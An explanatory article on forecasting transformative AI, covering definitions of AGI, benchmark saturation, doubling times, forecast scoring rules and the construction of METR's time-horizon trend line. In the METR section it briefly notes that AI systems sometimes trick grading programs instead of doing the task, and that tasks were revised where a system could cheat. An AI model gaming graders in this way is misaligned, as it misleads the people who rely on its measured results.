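# Forecasting transformative AI: trend lines, their critics and the track record

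## What transformative AI and trend lines are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. No AI system has had effects on that scale so far. To forecast when one might, many people start with a trend line. They gather measurements of AI systems from past years, fit a curve to them and extend it into the future. The measurements can be test scores, the amount of computation used to build a system, or the length of the tasks it can finish. Because these measurements don't capture effects on society, a forecaster also has to estimate what those effects would be if the trend continued. Proponents of rapid AI progress and sceptics disagree about how to make that estimate and about the trend line itself.

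### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky wanted to judge how much AI could matter compared with other causes, and so started from the largest changes in history. Transformative AI, on this definition, is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed version, which any one of the following would satisfy:

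- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

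Readers kept underestimating how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser also charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, on which the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious when an advance in AI would count as having caused a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Later forecasters have often used something measurable instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

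Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. LessWrong's wiki entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes it from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its capabilities. Either could come without the other. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science as a whole, but lack many ordinary human abilities. Conversely, a company could build a fully human-level system and keep it in-house, and society might hardly change while it did so. Karnofsky chose transformative AI as the broader target because he saw many possible paths to a transformation and thought that only some of them required replicating everything the human brain does. A target with more paths to it is likely to arrive sooner, so this choice affects the forecast.

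Definitions of AGI also vary with their purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that came out of work on international security and mentions military operations. OpenAI's charter, which describes the company's mission, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*.

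*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits human cognition into ten abilities, following a long-established theory from intelligence testing, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses this standard to show how a definition can decide the result in advance. If a system must match humans on every ability, one large gap is enough to fail it, however strong it is elsewhere. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition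 isn't general either.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

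Much of this looks like a disagreement about a word, though until recently money depended on the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract term under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The term appears to have lapsed in April 2026. An agreed definition would not end the argument either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

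### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems, usually as a percentage of correct answers. One of the best known is MMLU, an exam of knowledge and understanding across many subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve. The benchmark was then approaching saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish one system from another. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Tests designed to be extremely hard also saturate. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark.

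Saturation makes it hard to draw a long trend line. Researchers can write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the old one, and progress on one subject is a poor guide to progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores. That person might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. High scores can also mislead about usefulness. By 2018, language models were beating humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

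A percentage score can't go above 100, so forecasters look for measures with no upper limit. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity without a ceiling can grow exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. The doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Suppose that AI systems can handle one-minute tasks today and that the length doubles every year:

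| Year | Task length (minutes) | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 |

On ordinary graph paper, the early points sit near the bottom of the page and the final year's growth takes up half the height. A logarithmic scale spaces the axis by ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes as much room as the step from 32 to 64. The points then lie on a straight line, just as the right-hand column of the table rises by one each year. A quantity that starts at $x_0$ and has doubling time $d$ follows $x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log_2 x(t) = \log_2 x_0 + t/d$, a straight line with slope $1/d$, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the points bend upwards even on this scale, the doubling time is shrinking, and forecasters call the growth superexponential.

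The same formula gives a doubling time from two measurements. Second Thoughts reports METR's figures as about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about six years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings in 72 months, so one doubling took a little under seven months.

Small errors in the slope grow quickly when someone extends the line. In the example above, another six years of annual doubling would take the 64 minutes to about 68 hours. If the true doubling time were nine months, the answer would be about 273 hours. Errors in the target matter much less. With a seven-month doubling time, the line reaches a target ten times higher only about two years later. So a forecaster who trusts the slope can be fairly vague about the target and still produce a narrow range of dates, provided the target can be measured on the same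 axis as the trend. This works for "tasks that take a person a month" but not for "a transition comparable to the industrial revolution".

### What AI can do and what happens because of it

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, usually as a score on a test. A consequence forecast predicts what will happen in the world because of AI, such as job losses or faster growth. Someone can accept in late 2026 that AI has improved as fast as its boosters predicted, and that it now does many things it supposedly never would, and still ask where the economic growth and lost jobs are. If anything, the fast improvement makes the lack of visible disruption more puzzling. People often treat success at one kind of forecast as a reason to trust the other, and claims of vindication on both sides tend to depend on confusing the two.

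*Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* reproduces an example from Dourado, an economist, of how a technology can succeed without adding much to economic growth. In the days of dial-up internet, he watched a clip of a surfer at about one frame per second and concluded that online video would never work. He was completely wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would contribute nothing meaningful to economic growth.

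Sarma and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to its effects into stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, businesses build it into widely used products and routine work. It measurably affects productivity, employment or international politics only after that. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A Carnegie Endowment study lists some of the things a forecast about jobs must account for besides the speed of AI progress: how fast firms adopt the systems, how well the systems substitute for workers, how well firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost.

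The same person often forecasts both what AI will be able to do and how it will change the world. Hassabis, for example, has predicted that AGI may arrive within five to ten years and that its impact will be something like ten times that of the industrial revolution, at ten times the speed. The term "transformative AI" can hide the difference between these forecasts, because Karnofsky's short definition requires an actual transition, while his detailed version would count a system that *could* do most of the world's jobs, even if nobody had yet used it.

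### Ways of forecasting advanced AI

The RAND review is a convenient guide to the methods, although language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors then checked and revised. The main ones are these:

- **Expert surveys:** AI researchers give the date by which they expect a milestone, or its probability by a certain year.
- **Tournaments and prediction markets:** many forecasters, sometimes including "superforecasters" with a proven record on mostly short-range questions, put probabilities on precisely worded events and compete to be accurate.
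- **Trend extrapolation:** analysts extend past measurements of computing power, test scores or task length.
- **Explicit models:** researchers write down equations that link inputs such as computing power to a capability, for example by estimating when computers will have enough power to match a human brain.
- **Scenarios:** authors work out one possible future in detail, as *AI 2027* (2025) does for a rapid takeover of AI research by AI systems.

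These methods overlap a good deal. Models of computing power contain trend lines, and scenario writers use trend lines too, so agreement between methods is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Most of the methods forecast capabilities, and few directly address deployment or social change.

Trend lines became prominent fairly recently. When Karnofsky looked for useful trends in 2016, he found little he could use. The main candidate was the projected date when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power. He also gave little weight to surveys, because he thought respondents mostly answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with a few AI researchers.

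### Two kinds of sceptic

Some sceptics doubt that the trend is real or that it will last. They may argue that test questions have leaked into the models' training data, so that rising scores partly reflect memory. Or they may accept the past scores but expect progress to stall. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long argued that language models that generate text word by word can't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. The near-perfect mathematics scores of 2026 make a stall less plausible, but they can't refute LeCun's claim, which is about intelligence in general.

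Other sceptics accept the trend but doubt what people infer from it. Second Thoughts denies that METR's trend line shows AGI is five years away, because the tasks behind it are tidy and self-contained. METR rated the tasks' messiness on a 16-point scale, and its two harder sets averaged 3.2. Writing a good research paper would score at least 9. On this view, a system could handle month-long programming projects and still struggle with work that depends on colleagues, unclear goals or context that nobody has written down.

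Critics can also doubt what happens after the capability exists. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity and computing did. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, and they warn readers who were won over because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not have understood the thesis. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, is closer to the proponents. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one and will speed up growth. But he doesn't expect the growth rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict, because even if AI invented any number of cancer drugs, each would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

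## Why forecasts of transformative AI are hard to score

Meteorologists can check their forecasts by looking at several hundred days when they gave a 70% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. A single dry day proves little. Forecasts of transformative AI are often probabilities too, so in principle they can be scored the same way, but nobody can score most of them yet, and it's unclear whether anyone will ever score some of them.

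### Scoring rules and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The logarithmic score is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and the 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. For example, if a forecaster gives transformative AI a 0% chance of arriving this century and it does arrive, the Brier score is 1, which good forecasts on other questions can offset in the forecaster's average, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is any average that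 includes it.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose that Ann believes an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$. She should expect a Brier score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$, so she does best to announce what she believes. Some sensible-looking rules reward misreporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 60% would do best to announce 100%.

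Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, and checking this takes many forecasts. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 70%, then about three times in ten, fewer than six or more than eight of them will happen, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look somewhat off. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier and logarithmic scores reward calibration, but they also reward distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

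### One event is very little evidence

Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all. Suppose that Ann gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben gives it 10%. Their scores would be:

| Outcome | Ann's Brier score (50%) | Ben's Brier score (10%) | Ann's log score | Ben's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives by 2030 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| It doesn't | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

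Ann's forecast of 50% gets the same score whatever happens, while Ben's 10% gets either a very good score or a very bad one. Neither outcome would show who had the better judgment. If the true chance was 40%, Ann's number was closer, and over many events of this kind she would do better, with an average Brier score of 0.25 to Ben's 0.33 (lower is better). But there is only one event to score, and Ben would have a 60% chance of beating her on it.

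The ratio of the probabilities that two forecasters gave an outcome shows how far that outcome should move an onlooker towards one of them. Arrival by 2030 would favour Ann by 5 to 1. Non-arrival would favour Ben by only 1.8 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than their scores of 0.25 and 0.01 suggest.

Waiting is even less informative when the forecasts stretch over decades. Now suppose Ann expects a 10% chance in each year and Ben a 2% chance. Ann gives three years without the event a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and Ben gives it $0.98^3 = 0.941$, so if three years pass and nothing happens, the evidence favours Ben by about 1.3 to 1. An onlooker who started out undecided should then put about 56% on Ben's view, even though Ann's median date is about seven years away and Ben's about 34. The evidence in Ben's favour would reach 10 to 1 only after 27 years without the event.

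Pooling many questions about advanced AI is of limited help because the answers are correlated. A breakthrough or a long stall would settle most of them the same way, so 20 such questions may provide little more information than two or three. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main signs that the field is immature.

### Deciding whether it has happened

Scoring also requires people to agree on the outcome. After people declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, a forecaster who had predicted AGI by 2026 could have claimed success by Jensen Huang's standard but would have failed by Shane Legg's. The same disagreement had come up in January 2026. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an interview in which the host recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished everyone would agree that AGI was already behind us. Hassabis answered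 "absolutely not". His standard for AGI included physical skill and the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art.

Forecasters try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether an event has happened. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes several kinds from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. One question used a checklist for "advanced AI". A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions across many expert fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. Judges can check each item, but the question could stay unresolved for years because no company cared about the Atari game, or a system could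 pass every test and change very little.

Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, with forecasts for dates as late as 2100. A human judge can apply a definition as it was intended, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. For such distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of other skilled people. This gives a result without waiting until 2100, but a group that shares a mistake can score very well.

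Narrower targets don't remove the problem entirely. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded AI researchers' predictions for 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay, and found it hard and subjective to decide when AI had first reached each one.

### How the wording moves the date

In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Legg and these two groups were answering different questions, so their dates, about 20 years apart, are not directly comparable.

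Minimal AGI, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains it, is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The institute's panel had a much higher bar. Its AGI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A system that did ordinary office work about as well as an ordinary employee could satisfy Legg and fall far short of this. (A footnote to the institute's own post sets yet another bar, describing the target as beating "the top human performance".)

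The panel's dates also apply only if, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. If the condition is met, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50%, so their overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% of 50%), and AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said.

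It's easy to misreport a forecast about what a panel will think. In an earlier report on the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose a scenario as if they were forecasts of the scenario's probability. It corrected the text after critics noticed the error.

Legg and the panel disagree about timing as well as definitions. Legg has also said that full AGI, which covers the full range of human cognition up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived around 2028, full AGI would arrive in the early to mid-2030s. The panel's median expert gave the panel's own target only a 25% chance of being met by 2039, even assuming that it is met this century.

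The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave very different answers for different targets. Their median date for "advanced AI", the checklist with the Atari game, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, which the organisers defined as cheap systems that fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. Some of this variation is reasonable, because AGI and transformative AI are harder targets. But they also gave only a 3% chance to growth above 15% by 2100. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

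Surveys of AI researchers give dates that are hard to reconcile. The research group AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They did not expect an even chance that all occupations would be automated until 2098.

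Occupations are made of tasks, so in principle machines should be able to take over every occupation by the time they are better and cheaper than people at every task. But in the 2016 round, the forecast was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Alexander notes that Katja Grace, who led the survey, regarded the two questions as two ways of asking the same thing. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date involves economic deployment as well as capability, but the 2016 wording only required that machines "could be built" to do the work. AI Impacts says the reason for such a large gap is unclear.

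Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Many of them worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. The occupations question also came at the end of a list of particular jobs, which may have led people to picture something more concrete. The way a question is phrased also affects the answers. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which one image-recognition milestone had a 50% chance of being reached said 2020, while those asked for the probability of reaching it by 2026 also said 50%.

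A survey with fixed wording can still show a change in opinion. The every-task date moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest round. This movement is probably more informative than any single date, but it may lag behind events. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it samples from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

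### Most likely dates and medians

People often ask forecasters when transformative AI will "most likely" arrive, but the most likely year (the mode) can be far from the median, the date by which there is an even chance that it has arrived. At Ann's 10% a year, the chance that it arrives in the first year is 10%. The chance for the second year is 9%, since it can arrive then only if it didn't arrive in the first, and each later year is less likely still. So Ann's most likely year is next year, while her median is about seven years away and her average date is ten years away. Ben, at 2% a year, has the same most likely year, but his median is 34 years away and his average is 50.

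Distributions of AI dates are usually skewed, with a long tail of late years that pulls the median and the average later than the mode. In 2009 Legg published a probability curve for AGI. According to AIGazine, its most likely date was in the mid-2020s, while its average was close to 2028. Someone quoting that curve could make Legg look too early or about right, depending on which number they picked. The median also has an advantage over the average, because it can still be calculated when a forecast gives "never" a probability of up to 50%, while an average can't include "never" at all because it has no date.

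### Forecasts that move before they fall due

Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could take two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If AGI arrives in 2029, it is unclear which of these forecasts should count.

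Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to evidence, but scoring only the last version would make almost anyone look good. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance for nine years and 90% in the tenth, and it happens at the end of that year. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. The average over the ten years is 0.73, which more fairly reflects how useful the forecasts were to people who had to plan. Forecasting tournaments often average over time for this reason. Public statements by company leaders rarely come with a probability for each month, so nobody can score them this way.

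The direction of the changes also matters. A forecaster who expects to move a date closer next month should move it now. Hassabis's remark in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", is therefore slight evidence that he updates too slowly, although an honest forecaster can also move a date the same way several times after a run of surprises.

A larger shift came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved all their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, was responding mainly to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed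 the direction of the change but thought that many people were making an update they should have made months earlier.

Forecasters can also keep postponing the predicted date. Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI tend to put it about 30 years after the time of the forecast. If forecasts followed this pattern exactly, the predicted date would move one year later every year. Alexander tested this on the 32 milestones by comparing the 2016 survey with a repeat in 2022. The median date had moved three years later, halfway between not changing and moving the full six years. If a forecaster keeps postponing the date, the forecast never comes due, and the forecaster may look prescient if someone happens to have kept an answer that turns out to be right.

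### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of powerful AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Investors who believe the forecast may pay for more computing power, which would bring the date closer, or governments may respond to it by slowing development down.

Some forecasters want their forecasts to change how people respond to AI. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 on the condition that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they argue for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments agreed to a pause and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would have failed. Stating the condition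 is honest and probably necessary, but it leaves room for argument about how much slowing is "substantial", and forecasters whose date passes without the predicted event will have a reason to argue that the slowdown was large enough.

Conditional forecasts are more useful for decisions than unconditional ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The official would learn more from two forecasts, one with the policy and one without. But at most one of the two can be scored, because the policy will either be adopted or not.

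### Scoring nearer questions

The usual workaround is to score forecasters on questions that resolve in months or a few years. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, did this with an online quiz about AI progress. For many questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. About nine in ten ranges would have contained it if the readers were calibrated, but far fewer did because the ranges were much too narrow. The quiz takers were readers of his website rather than a panel of professionals, but AI researchers have done no better on some questions. In the 2022 survey that Alexander graded, eight of nine milestones came before the respondents' 90% ranges began, and a few had already happened when the survey went out.

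Results like these are a good reason to widen a forecast range for a date in the 2040s, but a weaker guide to whether to move it earlier or later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes from 18 months of forecasts that most people expected too little progress, but near-term accuracy may not carry over to distant dates.

A short-term question can stand in for a long-term one only if people with different long-range views expect different answers to it. For example, people who expect AGI soon might give an 80% chance that an AI system will reach a certain test score by next year, while those who expect it late give 40%. If a system reaches the score, that favours the early camp by 2 to 1; if none does, that favours the late camp by 3 to 1. Either result is stronger evidence than three years of waiting provided in the case of Ann and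 Ben. If both camps give 80%, the result is no evidence for either side, however precise the test is.

In the survey that produced the 2050 date, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate rather than 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Nearly all the progress that the experts had expected by the end of the year had happened by then. The 2050 date should move earlier if the experts chose it because they expected time horizons to grow slowly. But the result barely affects their reasoning if they chose it because they doubt that skill at well-defined software tasks carries over to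 every office job.

Researchers can ask forecasters to state in advance how particular results would change their forecasts. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical results. With only 18 participants, the survey is more a trial of the method than a source of numbers. But once such answers are on record, a forecaster who said that a certain result would bring the date of transformative AI forward by ten years can't easily dismiss that result if it occurs.

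The questions must also resolve clearly, and there must be enough of them, on different enough subjects, that a single surprise doesn't decide them all. They also have to be relevant to the specific claim being tested. In 2024 Legg gave AGI an even chance by 2028 but said that deploying it in practice was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores could support his date for AGI but would provide little evidence for his claim about deployment, which needs its own near-term questions about prices, robots and how many firms are using the systems.

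## How a capability trend line is made

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the most influential trend line in AI forecasting. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits it with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR drew the chart in five steps, and its choices at each step affect the line: it selected tasks, timed people doing them, ran AI systems on the same tasks, estimated a time horizon for each system and fitted a line through the estimates.

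### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these for old models like GPT-2, which could do almost nothing else. Another 97 tasks come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and then write a program that does it. The other seven are machine-learning research problems, which METR rated at eight hours each. A program grades every answer.

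METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed them. Their attempts, over 800 of them, took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. METR left out failed attempts, which made up about half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute. Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no timings.

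Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, discusses these choices in a later note for METR. Ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher. Counting failed attempts would also have raised the estimated task lengths, because giving up after six hours is some evidence that a task takes longer than that. But Kwa says testers often failed for irrelevant reasons.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where the grading program gives a score on a scale, METR set the pass mark at roughly the level human testers reached. Its staff also check suspicious runs, because AI systems sometimes trick the grading program instead of doing the task.

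### Fitting a time horizon

AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR assumes that the success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve. If $h$ is the system's time horizon and $t$ is the length of the task, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When the task is exactly as long as the time horizon, $t/h$ is 1 and the chance is 50%. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$, so the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Solving for $t$ gives the task length at which the system should succeed with any chosen probability $p$:

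$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For 80% this is $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose that a system makes ten attempts at each of five tasks:

| Task length (minutes) | Successes out of 10 | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 81% |
| 30 | 7 | 68% |
| 60 | 5 | 50% |
| 120 | 3 | 32% |
| 240 | 2 | 19% |

The fitting program finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make these results most probable, which are $h = 60$ minutes and $\beta \approx 1.06$. The 80% horizon is then about 16 minutes. The gap is similar for real systems, whose 80% horizons in the original paper were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

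Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, failing a few very easy tasks can raise a system's 50% horizon. The failures make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

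### Fitting the trend line

The last step is to plot each system's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and fit a straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{date}.$$

If dates are measured in years, $b$ is the number of doublings per year. Suppose the system in the table is the newest of three, released a year apart, with horizons of 5, 20 and 60 minutes. For three points spaced a year apart, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the rise from the first to the last. Here that is $\log_2(60/5)/2 \approx 1.79$ doublings a year, or one doubling every 6.7 months.

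The paper's measured horizons range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the line fitted to them shows a doubling every 207 days. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons gave almost the same doubling time, 204 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't force the points onto a straight line.

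METR trusts the slope more than the individual points. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same. The individual points are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a METR note, Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

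This defence works for errors that affect old and new systems alike. An error that affects only the longest tasks would move only the newest points, and so change the recent slope.

### Revisions and the ceiling

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the grading had errors or a system could cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31.

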